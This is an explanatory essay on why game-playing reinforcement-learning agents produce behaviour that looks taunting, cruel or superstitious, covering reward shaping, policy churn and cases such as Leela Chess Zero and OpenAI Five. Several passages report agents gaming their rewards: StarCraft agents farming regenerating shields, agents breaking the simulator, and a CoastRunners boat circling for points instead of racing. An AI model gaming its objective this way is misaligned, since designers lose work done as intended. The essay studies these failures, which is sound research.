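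John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and published a different interpretation in 1971. They recorded what the birds did at each point between feedings. Activities such as turning and pacing occurred mostly early in the interval, when food was not due, and the birds mostly pecked as the next feeding approached. Chance rewards should have produced a different habit in each bird, but the behaviour just before food was much the same in all of them. Early in training, the birds had usually been doing something else when the food arrived, yet pecking still became dominant. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the expectation of food brought out behaviour that pigeons already associate with food, and that accidental reward explained much less than Skinner had thought.

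The best-documented parallel in game-playing agents raises the same difficulty. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested A2C, a policy-gradient method, on games with misleading rewards. In one game, Invest, the agent collects coins and can give some to three bankers. The green banker takes 3 points, disappears, and returns 5 points after 30 time steps. The red banker takes 7 points and returns 15 after 60 steps, and the blue banker takes 5 and returns 10 after 90.

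The researchers trained five agents from different random starting points, and all five learned the same peculiar routine. Each agent collected the coins, paid the green banker, ran to a corner on the far right and waited there. When the banker returned, the agent ran back, paid again and returned to its corner. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Going to the corner had no effect on the payment, and waiting beside the banker would have let the agent reinvest sooner.

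Bontrager and colleagues suggest that each agent had once wandered off after investing and happened to be in that spot when the money arrived. They also noticed that the run to the corner took about as long as the payout took to arrive, so the habit may also have helped with timing. An agent that saw only the screen could use its own position as a rough clock, with the far corner as a sign that the money was due. At first, paying a banker only lost the agent points, and the agents learned to avoid the blue banker, then the red, then the green. To learn that investing pays, an agent had to connect the investment with a reward 30 steps later, but the A2C method counted rewards over only five steps before relying on its estimate of future reward.

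Comparing the five runs helps separate chance from common causes, as comparing the birds did for Staddon and Simmelhag. The choice between the top and bottom corners varied between runs, so chance probably settled it. The agents travelled far to the right in every run, which suggests a common cause such as the need to track the delay. This habit may have helped them learn to invest at all, even though it later limited their score. Their average of 69.6 points was higher than the scores of five of the six planning programs the researchers tried on the game, but the best planner scored 190.

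### Habits that come and go

These explanations assume that a habit lasts once training has produced it. Neural-network policies are less stable than that. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much an agent's policy changes in a single update. For each situation s, they added up the changes in the probabilities of all actions:

W = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

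Here π is the policy before the update and π′ is the policy after it. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, W is 1 in situations where the update changes that action and 0 otherwise. The average of W is then the share of situations in which the agent's action changes.

In tests of two kinds of Q-learning agent on 15 Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of situations for one kind and 6% for the other. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that it would take 1,000 updates to change the action in 10% of situations. At the 9% rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action in each situation nearly a million times on average. After the agents had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations, including for *Pong* agents that arguably already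 played perfectly.

Schaul and colleagues mainly attribute the changes to the fact that every update is noisy and alters parameters the network uses in all situations. When they replaced the deep network with a simple linear function partway through training, the changes dropped sharply. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same problem as unexpected changes in the network's output for situations outside the training batch. An agent may therefore start making a gesture that has never coincided with a good result. An update based on unrelated experience can raise the gesture's estimated value slightly above that of the alternatives, and the next update can lower it again.

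A policy can change this much and still play well partly because many different policies earn the same return. Schaul and colleagues call the set of such policies a null space. It is large when some actions have no effect, as when an agent presses a direction key while its character is falling, or when several routes lead to the same place. In Catch, their simple test game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, the best policy can choose between equally good actions in most situations.

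However, most of the changes the researchers examined in Atari games were not swaps between actions that the game treats as identical, and adding more redundant actions made little difference. The changes became less frequent when the researchers used an algorithm that widens the gap between the best and second-best actions, which suggests that many were between actions the agent rated almost equally. This does not prove that the changes were harmless.

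The changes can also help the agent explore. Agents that never acted at random after the initial phase of training often learned well anyway, because their preferred actions kept changing. Schaul and colleagues expect this exploration to favour actions that already look nearly as good as the best one. If so, an agent is more likely to try a harmless gesture than a fatal move. The main results come from Q-learning, but a preliminary test found hints of similar instability in some agents that learn a policy directly. A taunt-like act in one saved copy of an agent may therefore be a passing accident that may not appear in a copy saved slightly earlier or later.

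### Swinging at empty air

An agent can also use an aggressive action freely where it has no consequences and avoid it where it does. In Fanti (2023), *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, two agents move around a room, collect items that restore their health, and try to stay inside a shrinking safe zone. Each agent can hit whatever is directly in front of it with a short weapon. In one variant, agents receive +1 for every step alive and −1 for every step dead, with no reward for killing. The game ends when only one agent remains.

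After 10 million steps of training, the agents in this variant used the attack action constantly when no opponent was in range, but almost never when one was. To an onlooker, this could easily look like a threat or bravado from someone afraid to fight.

The rewards explain the restraint. Killing the opponent ends the game, so the survivor stops earning 1 point per step. With Fanti's discount factor of 0.99, another 100 steps alive are worth about 63 points at the start of those steps, so a kill can forfeit a lot of reward. In a different variant, the game continued until both agents were dead, so killing the opponent did not cut off the survivor's reward. The agents in that variant almost always attacked an opponent in range.

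The swings at empty air had no such drawback. Their advantage was probably close to zero, so training would not have discouraged them. This explains why they persisted but not how often they occurred, because an agent with no preference could just as well never swing. When Fanti added boxes to the room and kept the same rewards, the agents attacked only when a box was in range. Chance, or habits left over from early training, may explain the difference.

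Fanti judged the behaviour by watching recordings and did not count the attacks, but the design of the game rules out a taunt in the strict sense. An agent could observe a visible opponent's health, position, direction and speed, but not whether that opponent was attacking, so the other player could not perceive a swing that missed.

### When every move wins

Sometimes the choice between moves makes no difference for a whole stage of a game. When many moves guarantee a win and there is no penalty for delay, the value of the position stays the same whichever of these moves the agent makes.

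Leela Chess Zero, also known as Lc0, is the clearest example. Its bizarre win against Chiron was one of many. In April 2020, a user complained in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play*, a discussion on the project's forum, that giving away pieces for nothing was very bad style and lowered the engine's rating. The next month, Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess engine OliThink, said in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, that "it appears like LC0 is torturing the losing side". He described Leela throwing away pieces in won endgames and playing properly only when it was close to a draw under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

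Brausch's example was a game against Stockfish, another leading engine, that he considered won for Leela from move 40. By move 123, Stockfish had only its king left, and Leela had a knight and a pawn two squares from promotion. Leela took 12 more moves to promote the pawn, and promoted it to a rook instead of the stronger queen. On move 143 it moved the rook that was protecting its knight, and Stockfish's king captured the knight. A king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king in at most 16 moves. Leela took 49, giving checkmate on move 192, just inside the fifty-move limit.

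#### Why Leela wandered

Leela's network has one output that suggests moves and another that evaluates positions. Lc0 (2023) explains that the evaluation originally predicted only the expected score, and that from February 2019 it predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Neither version predicts how soon a win will come.

The engine combines the network with a search of possible continuations. At each step, the search explores the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached after that move. U is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves that the network suggests strongly and for moves that the search has rarely tried. If every move has a Q close to 1, the moves barely differ in Q, so U largely determines which one the search explores most. Networks of this type also learn to suggest the moves that earlier searches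 chose, so an arbitrary preference can pass from one network to the next.

Chess engines usually display their evaluation in pawns, which hides how flat the value is. Lc0 (2020) gives the formula that the engine adopted that spring to convert its expected score q, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, into hundredths of a pawn:

90 × tan(1.5637541897 × q)

By this formula, an advantage of 20 pawns corresponds to q = 0.976 and an advantage of 40 pawns to q = 0.990. The extra 20 pawns would be an enormous difference to a human player, but they change the expected score by only 0.014.

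The final stage of Brausch's game fits this explanation. At move 145, Leela displayed an advantage of about 50 pawns. This fell to about 7 by move 183, as the fifty-move limit approached. Presumably more continuations in its search ended in a draw, so the choice of move began to matter again. By move 186, Leela had found a forced mate.

Users disagreed about the cause. Later in the same thread, one pointed out that finding any winning line is very different from finding the shortest one. Another recalled that a version of the engine Komodo that used the same kind of search also dragged out its endgames, and that its developers blamed the combination of this search with endgame databases. A database that marks positions only as won, drawn or lost can produce the same flatness as a network, so both explanations depend on an evaluation that does not distinguish fast wins from slow ones.

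#### Does Leela know how to win?

Leela might also have wandered because it was bad at endgames. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested this by comparing its moves with tablebases, which contain the correct result of every position with few pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that kept the win was correct however long it delayed mate.

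Leela did very well by this standard. With king and rook against king, the ending that took 49 moves in Brausch's game, a strong network made no mistakes in 24,692 positions, even without search. With king and queen against king and rook, the network alone made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.6 million positions. A search of 400 simulations per move reduced this to 46.

Haque's (2021) thesis, also called *On the Road to Perfection*, added a harder ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen), with a sample of 830,716 positions. The table shows the percentage of positions in which Leela made a mistake.

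| Simulations per move | Won positions | Drawn positions | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1.137 | 5.186 | 1.857 |
| 400 | 0.040 | 0.297 | 0.086 |
| 800 | 0.025 | 0.170 | 0.052 |
| 1,600 | 0.011 | 0.105 | 0.028 |

These results make it unlikely that Leela dragged out simple endgames because it could not distinguish winning moves from drawing ones. They do not show how often it wasted moves. Haque and colleagues left that question, and the risk of a draw under the fifty-move rule, for future work.

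The error rates also allow a rough estimate of how much wandering lowers Leela's expected score. Suppose Leela makes 100 unnecessary moves in positions like those in the sample, with an independent 0.011% chance of a mistake on each move. The chance of at least one mistake is about 1.1%. If a mistake turns the win into a draw, and the objective counts only wins, the expected score falls from 1 to about 0.989. So even this objective gives a very weak reason to finish quickly, which an error in the evaluation can easily hide.

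#### Restoring a preference for short wins

In May 2020, Lc0 added a "moves left" output, which predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would steer the search towards shorter wins and reduce what they called "shuffling". They also planned to use it in the training games, so that later networks would learn not to shuffle.

According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the search adds a small bonus to moves that shorten a win, but only when the value of the position is above 0.80. The bonus is the estimated number of moves saved multiplied by a constant, up to a maximum of 0.03. Lc0 used a constant of 0.0027 in the final of a computer chess championship. With that setting, in a position with a value close to 1, a move that shortens the game by ten moves gains about 0.027, which is easily enough to break a tie between two winning moves. The maximum keeps the engine from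 giving up much of its chance of winning to shorten the game.

In *Lc0 soon to support chess960*, Karlson Pfannschmidt, who had helped to train an early network with the new output, told users to expect much less shuffling in won positions. In *Lc0 Game Length*, a 2021 discussion on TalkChess, Brian Richardson gave his informal judgement that the output did not appear to make Leela stronger but tended to reduce its "trolling". If he is right, most of the apparent cruelty had little effect on Leela's results, contrary to the complaint that it lost Leela rating points. A bonus for speed would have removed behaviour that came from a wish to humiliate the opponent only if that wish was weaker than the bonus.

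Discounting can have a similar effect. With γ = 0.999 per move, a certain win in 10 moves is worth 0.990 and one in 60 moves 0.942. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.904 and 0.547. Even so, wasting one move lowers the value of a ten-move win by only 0.001 with γ = 0.999 and 0.009 with γ = 0.99. If the errors in the agent's estimates are larger than that, it will still waste moves.

Strong discounting also encourages risk. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain win in 60 moves and a line that wins in 10 moves 70% of the time and otherwise draws. With γ = 0.99, the risky line is worth 0.7 × 0.904 = 0.633, more than the 0.547 of the certain win. A small, capped bonus mostly avoids this problem because it matters only when the chances of winning are nearly equal.

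#### AlphaGo's slack moves

When AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was ahead, it often gave up points for no obvious reason, playing what Go players call slack moves. A win by half a point counts as much in Go as a win by twenty, and AlphaGo tried to maximise its probability of winning and ignored the margin. In the first game of its 2017 match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, it won by half a point.

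An agent can also play a slack move because it makes winning more likely, not because it is indifferent between moves. Suppose one move has a 98% chance of leading to a ten-point win, and a quieter move has a 99% chance of leading to a one-point win. AlphaGo should choose the quieter move because it is more likely to win. Losing the knight brought Leela no comparable benefit, since a king and rook are no safer than a king, rook and knight.

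A human opponent could easily misread either program. AlphaGo's slack moves could look exactly like the deliberately poor move of the Go player in Temsiririrkkul and colleagues' survey, although AlphaGo's objective did not reward it for sending a message.

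## How reward shaping produces behaviour that looks social

Leela and AlphaGo could waste moves because they were rewarded only for the result of the game. Most video game agents also receive smaller rewards during the game, such as points for damage, kills or progress around a track. An act that looks cruel, vain or cowardly may therefore earn the agent a reward, even if it does nothing to help it win.

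### Why designers add intermediate rewards

An agent learns nothing from a reward it never receives. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, a player must bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon to the surface. Dharna and colleagues explain that success is so rare that rewarding it alone gives an agent no usable signal. In self-play, one side usually wins, but it is hard to work out which actions were responsible. A match of *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's main building, lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, the team of agents trained for this game, made about 20,000 moves per match.

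Intermediate rewards give an agent feedback sooner. Agents for *NetHack* usually train on the game's score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly. They were collecting points where it was easy to do so, though a spectator might think they were bullying the weak.

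### Which extra rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards without changing what the agent should do. The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

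F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's discount factor. The agent receives extra reward for entering a more promising state and loses it if it leaves. Ng and his co-authors proved that adding this reward does not change which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Other forms of extra reward do not have this guarantee, and in some games they make a bad policy the best one.

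The proof is short. Over a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The remaining term depends only on where the game started, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and the best one stays the best. If the game ends, its final state needs a potential of 0, or another term would be left over.

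Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how reward shaping can go wrong without a potential. A cyclist moves along a row of positions that leads to a goal worth 100 points, and loses 1 point per move. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the cyclist can gain 1 point per round trip indefinitely without reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, a move back loses 4 points. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the added reward.

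Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Potential-based shaping does not remove pointless behaviour that was already there. If crouching over a beaten opponent made no difference to the return before shaping, it makes no difference afterwards, because the potentials change the return by the same amount whether or not the agent crouches. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potentials sped up learning only marginally, though the results depended much less on the size of the extra rewards.

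### Several agents learning at once

In a game with several learning agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the potentials shift the return of every policy an agent could choose by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The agent's best replies therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria, however many agents receive extra rewards.

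This does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested that with two Q-learning agents in a small game. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 points and a risky one. After the risky choice, the agents receive 10 points if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they pick different ones. Over 100 runs, agents without shaping settled on the 10-point outcome 72% of the time. With potentials that favoured matching actions, they always did. With potentials that favoured mismatched actions, they never reached that outcome or learned to mismatch. They settled on the safe option instead, which is also an equilibrium of the original game.

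The researchers then gave another set of agents plain bonuses for entering certain states, including 30 points for the mismatch. Since a mismatch now earned 20 points overall, these agents learned to mismatch.

So if a game has both a peaceful and a hostile equilibrium, a potential could lead the agents to the hostile one, but it can't create a new hostile equilibrium. The earlier proofs also assume that a state's potential stays the same throughout learning, whereas designers often adjust their rewards during training, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) pointed out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*.

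### Hitting a shield that grows back

The clearest case of reward shaping producing what looks like torment comes from *StarCraft II*, where agents let their enemies' shields recover and then shot them down again. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build the training environment, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, told the story for the collection by Dharna and colleagues. In this environment, two small armies fight, and a separate agent controls each unit on the learning side. The designers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy quickly, and they rewarded damage to shields as well as to hit points. According to Samvelyan, the agents passed up chances to finish off the units with recovering shields, which belonged to the Protoss, one of the game's races.

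This example uses invented numbers to show why waiting earned more reward. Suppose an enemy has a 50-point shield and 50 hit points. The agent receives 1 point for each point of damage and a bonus of 10 for the kill, and γ is 1. The agent has time to strip the shield four times, and the shield recovers three times in between.

| What the agent does | Return with reward for damage | Return with a potential |
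|---|---|---|
| Kills the enemy at once | 110 | 110 |
| Strips the shield four times, then kills | 260 | 110 |
| Strips the shield four times and never kills | 200 | 100 |

With plain rewards for damage, each recovery gives the agent another 50 points to collect. A bigger kill bonus is a poor remedy, because an agent that delays can often still collect it at the end. Suppose the bonus is B and an agent that delays still gets the kill nine times out of ten. An immediate kill is worth 100 + B, while delaying is worth 200 + 0.9 × (50 + B) on average. The bonus would have to exceed 1,450 points for an immediate kill to be worth more.

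In the last column, the potential is minus the sum of the enemy's remaining shield and hit points, so it starts at −100 and reaches 0 when the enemy dies. The agent still earns 1 point for each point of damage, but it now loses 1 for each point the enemy recovers. Four strips and three recoveries earn 200 − 150 = 50 points, the same as a single strip, and the kill adds 50 for the hit points and 10 for the bonus. If the enemy survives with its shield down, the potential at the end is −50. The theorem requires the final potential to be 0, so the last step adds 50 points. The total from shaping is therefore 100 whatever the agent does, and the three courses differ only in the kill bonus.

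The potential stops the agent from gaining reward by delaying the kill but does not penalise the delay; discounting does. With γ = 0.99, if the kill comes 60 steps later, shaping still contributes 100 points, but the kill bonus shrinks from 10 to about 5.5.

Samvelyan's account is an anecdote, with no figures for how often the agents did this. His explanation still fits well, because the behaviour occurred with the units whose shields recover. The explanation does not depend on the victim noticing or reacting, so the behaviour was not a taunt. The designers later closed the loophole, and the agents then found a way to break the simulator.

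An agent can fall into this kind of loop whenever it can collect a reward repeatedly from the same source. Dharna and colleagues also retell the story of an agent trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The agent circled in a lagoon and knocked over three targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

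### Profit from the other side's losses

The StarCraft agents received points for damage because their designers listed damage as an event worth rewarding. Many competitive systems reward harm more generally, by subtracting the opponents' reward from the agent's own:

r′ = r(own) − m · r(opponents)

With m = 1 the rewards are zero-sum, so at every step of the game, stopping the opponents from collecting a reward is worth as much as collecting one of the same size. If only the final result counted, hindering the opponents would be rewarded only when it changed who won.

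Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, varied m in a commercial game. Two teams skate around an oval arena, each trying to carry a ball past a series of checkpoints and throw it through a goal. A team received a reward of 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for each checkpoint it passed and 2 for each point it scored, and its opponents received a proportional penalty.

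Suppose a tackle lowers the other team's chance of scoring one point from 50% to 30% and has no other effect. The tackle is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 with full penalties, 0.2 with half penalties and nothing without penalties. The trained agents' behaviour roughly followed this pattern. With full penalties, they played cautiously and defensively, and never tried for goals worth several points. With half penalties, they attacked more and still defended well. Without penalties, they quickly learned to score the bigger goals but took longer to learn to defend.

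The agents could not see the score or the time, because the developers wanted to reuse the agents in different versions of the game. They could not tell when an opposing team was hopelessly behind, so they could not ease off in response. Human opponents could mistake this for running up the score to humiliate them.

Subtracting the other side's reward can also discourage opponents from cooperating. If both sides can earn points for progress, they may do best by letting each other make progress. OpenAI (2018) subtracted the other team's average reward in *Dota 2* to stop its agents from finding situations that were good for both sides. Iskander and colleagues noted that, when they used no penalties, training against a range of earlier agents helped prevent the rival teams from collaborating.

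#### Rewards for style

Iskander and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for passing the ball and for skating on the arena's walls. Both attempts failed because the agents quickly unlearned how to score and collected the new rewards instead.

Only the player with the ball received the reward for wall skating, which was at most 0.003, at the highest position. If the agent received it at every step, it would need about 667 steps at the top of the wall to match the reward for a single point. But each training episode ended with a goal, so scoring also stopped the agent from collecting more reward for skating. As a result, the agent rode the wall with the ball and made no attempt to win. In a human player, this would count as what Temsiririrkkul and colleagues call showing off, but here the agent was rewarded for it, even though the developers wanted a different behaviour.

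When the developers removed these rewards, the agents still learned to pass, and they still learned to skate on the walls to avoid opponents. The same movement can therefore come from a reward for the movement itself or from its usefulness in the game, and a short recording may not show which.

Every player on a team received the team's rewards and penalties, even for events it had no part in. Iskander and colleagues warned that this makes agents prone to superstition. They used larger batches to counter it, and also blocked actions that were impossible at a given moment. Before they blocked these actions, training with penalties eventually produced agents that did nothing, which an observer could have mistaken for sulking.

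### The rewards of OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's paper on the system that beat the world champions, lists all the system's rewards. "Creeps" are the computer-controlled soldiers that fight for each side. Team rewards go to all five heroes, and the others go only to the hero concerned.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
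| Change in the health of the main building | 5 for all of its health | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25, 3 or 4.5, depending on the tower | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying the last enemy barracks | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Team |
| Death of the courier that carries the team's items | −2 | Team |
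| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy creep | −0.16 | Hero |
| Killing a creep of one's own side | 0.15 | Hero |
| Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | Hero |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Hero |
| Gold spent, per unit | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Change in health | 2 for all of the hero's health | Hero |
| Change in mana, the energy used for spells | 0.75 for all of the hero's mana | Hero |
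| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | Hero |

The entry for killing an enemy hero is −0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have rewards of their own, and the designers thought the sum was too high. The negative entry therefore doesn't show that OpenAI wanted a merciful agent. dfarhi (2018), in *Dota Reward Function*, an earlier list of the project's rewards with some different weights, confirms that the total for a kill is still positive.

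In a hypothetical example, a hero kills an enemy at half health and gains 300 gold and 300 experience. The gold is worth 1.8 and the experience 0.6, and the correction subtracts 0.6, leaving 1.8. The enemy loses 1 for dying and about 1.44 for its remaining health, because the formula weights the last half of a hero's health more heavily than the first. OpenAI subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's, so this loss of 2.44, divided among five enemies, adds about 0.49 to the reward of the killer and each teammate. The killer's total is about 2.3, leaving aside any health the enemy regains when it returns to the game.

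The designers limited this incentive in two ways. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so the same kill after half an hour would earn about 0.5 points, compared with 5 for the win. They also made the heroes share more of their rewards as training went on. With complete sharing, the killer gains no more from a kill than its teammates do.

The health term largely avoids the StarCraft problem. OpenAI Five gains points when an enemy hero loses health and loses them when the enemy heals. Gold and experience work differently, since a hero keeps the reward even after spending or losing the gold. The paper therefore describes the whole scheme as only loosely modelled on potentials, without their guarantees.

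Some of these rewards favour acts that look spiteful or relentless. OpenAI directly rewarded agents for killing their own side's creeps, a standard tactic among human players that keeps the enemy from profiting from the creeps' deaths. In the first game against the world champions, OpenAI Five's heroes attacked a tower together. Just before it fell, a few human players arrived to save it, and most of the agents chased them a fair distance away. The rewards for damage and kills gave the agents a reason to chase, but driving off defenders also helps win the game, and we can't tell from one recorded chase which reason explains it.

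In a small OpenAI experiment, agents rewarded only for winning or losing learned much more slowly, but they came to beat a scripted opponent consistently. They appeared weaker early in the game, yet they had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. Coordinated aggression in *Dota 2* therefore doesn't depend on a reward for kills. Creep blocking, in which a hero stands in the way of its own creeps to slow them down, is a similar case. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach this to its earlier one-on-one bot, but a later two-against-two model learned it without one.

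### Bullying and timidity on the race track

Penalties can also produce what look like character traits. Sony AI trained an agent, GT Sophy, to race against people in the driving game *Gran Turismo Sport*. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the agent's driving etiquette changed with the penalties for collisions.

The first agents received a penalty for every collision, including those another driver caused. They were sometimes too cautious, braking around opponents or giving way to them. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone.

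The team next tried to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. Fault is hard to define, and every rule they wrote still let an agent cause some collisions without a penalty. Just over a week before a public race in July 2021, the agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them so aggressively that the test drivers said the agents would be thrown out for poor sportsmanship.

A rough calculation shows how both failures arise. Suppose overtaking earns g points and leads to a collision with probability p, and the penalty for a collision is c points. Overtaking raises the agent's expected score if g is greater than p × c. With g = 1, p = 0.2 and c = 10, the expected penalty is 2, so the agent stays behind. If a loophole reduces c to 0 for some kinds of contact, the agent has no reason to avoid them, and it will have a reason to shove a rival aside if that makes overtaking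 easier.

The final version gave agents a small penalty for any collision and larger penalties for clear misconduct. One of the larger penalties grew with the square of the speed at which the agent ran into the car ahead, so a difference of 20 kilometres per hour brought four times the penalty of a difference of 10. On one track, a further penalty covered collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. In the July race, the agents received two collision infractions and a warning, and the human drivers received one infraction.

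The small general penalty no longer made the agents timid, partly because they had become better drivers. In the calculation, if p falls from 0.2 to 0.05, overtaking becomes worthwhile again even with c = 10. The same penalty can therefore make unskilled agents timid but leave skilled ones confident.

Training opponents also mattered. Sony AI trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they raced against the July agent's successor. Those trained against aggressive, accident-prone agents learned to keep away from other cars and were not very competitive. A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents gave the best results on both counts. An observer who saw only the finished agents could easily mistake the effects of penalties, skill and training opponents for temperament.

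### Agents that learn their own rewards

In these cases, a researcher can look up what the designers rewarded. That is harder with DeepMind's agents for a version of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. In the game, two teams try to capture each other's flag, and a player can "tag" an opponent to send them back to their starting point. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) explain in *Capture the Flag* that the only outside signal was whether the agent's team had won the match. Agents that learned from this signal by ordinary self-play stayed close to the level of random play.

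The successful agents also had internal rewards. Each of 30 agents converted the game's points into rewards in its own way, so one might, for example, get a large reward for capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's policy to collect more of its internal reward. A slower process of selection across the population adjusted the internal rewards themselves, favouring those that led to more wins.

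Suppose such an agent has an internal reward for tagging and keeps tagging a helpless opponent after the match is decided. Its designers never chose to reward tagging at that moment, and it doesn't help the agent win. But the algorithm that trains the policy treats it like any other rewarded act. Selection would work against this habit only if it made the agent lose matches. So "unrewarded" is ambiguous here, and anyone who applies the word to such an agent's behaviour has to specify whether they mean unrewarded by the match result or by the agent's internal reward.

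The internal rewards could also explain why a habit appears and later fades. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the agents learned to follow their teammates and to camp in the opponents' base, as human players do. Following teammates became less common as the agents learned to divide up the work. Camping can feel like harassment to the opposing team, but it also puts an agent in a good position to take the flag. A researcher would need to know the agent's internal rewards at that stage of training to tell whether one of them sustained the camping.

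### Punishing others for breaking a pointless rule

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022), agents punished one another for eating a harmless berry, which looks like a clear case of gratuitous social behaviour.

The agents gathered berries of several colours. One kind was poisonous, but its effects came so late that the agents had trouble connecting them with the berry. In some versions of the game this berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it acquired a visible mark that allowed others to punish it. Another version added a "silly rule" that made a harmless berry taboo as well. Agents in that version learned to enforce and follow the rules better, and earned more reward overall, because the extra offences gave them more practice at punishing.

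However, the game rewarded agents for punishing marked agents and took reward from those they punished, so the punishment was not spontaneous. The researchers also chose which berries left a mark. In Gathering, by contrast, agents received no reward for hitting a rival.

The game gave agents no reward for obeying the taboo. They learned to leave the harmless berry alone because others punished those who ate it, and the others did so because the designers had rewarded punishing. Obedience is a better example of an unrewarded social behaviour than punishing, though it depended on that reward.

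## Provoking and confusing an opponent

The berry-gatherers that obeyed a pointless taboo did so because of how other agents would react. Similarly, a gesture that has no physical effect on the game can be valuable if the opponent plays worse after seeing it.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

Suppose an agent bobs up and down in view of its opponent. Let b stand for what the opponent does next, and V(b) for the return the agent can then expect. The bobbing changes the agent's expected return by

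Σ_b [π_opp(b | bobbing) − π_opp(b | no bobbing)] · V(b)

Here π_opp is the opponent's policy. The sum is zero if the opponent cannot see the bobbing or does not react to it. But suppose the opponent either hangs back, and the agent wins 50% of the time, or charges, and the agent wins 70%. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent's expected reward is 0 if the opponent hangs back and 0.4 if it charges. If bobbing raises the chance of a charge from 20% to 50%, it increases the expected reward by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the policy gradient will make it more common. The agent needs no concept of anger or confusion for this to happen. If the opponent's policy never changes, its reactions are part of the agent's environment.

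In a zero-sum game, the opponent loses the same 0.12. If the opponent is learning too, training discourages it from charging when it sees the bobbing. Because the gesture has no other effect, the opponent can ignore it without any loss, so bobbing gives no advantage at a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

Feints are more durable than empty taunts because a raised weapon sometimes precedes a real blow, so an opponent that ignores every raised weapon will get hit. In the penalty shootout designed by Bansal and colleagues, the kicker learned to move quickly left and right near the ball to fool the defender. OpenAI's 2017 bot for one-on-one *Dota 2* matches learned what Engadget's *AI beats top 'Dota 2' players in one-on-one matches* (2017) calls "raze faking": it started the animation of an attack spell so that the enemy dodged an attack that never came. An empty taunt carries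 no such threat, so it can keep working only against an opponent with a weakness that training has not removed.

### A bot that invited attack

The clearest documented case of provocation comes from the same bot. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a test on 9 August 2017, a few hours before the bot was due to play Arteezy, one of the world's best players. The latest version lost a lot of health in the first wave, the opening clash of the match, and the team considered going back to an older version. Then they noticed that the rest of its play was excellent, and that its early loss of health baited other bots into attacking it.

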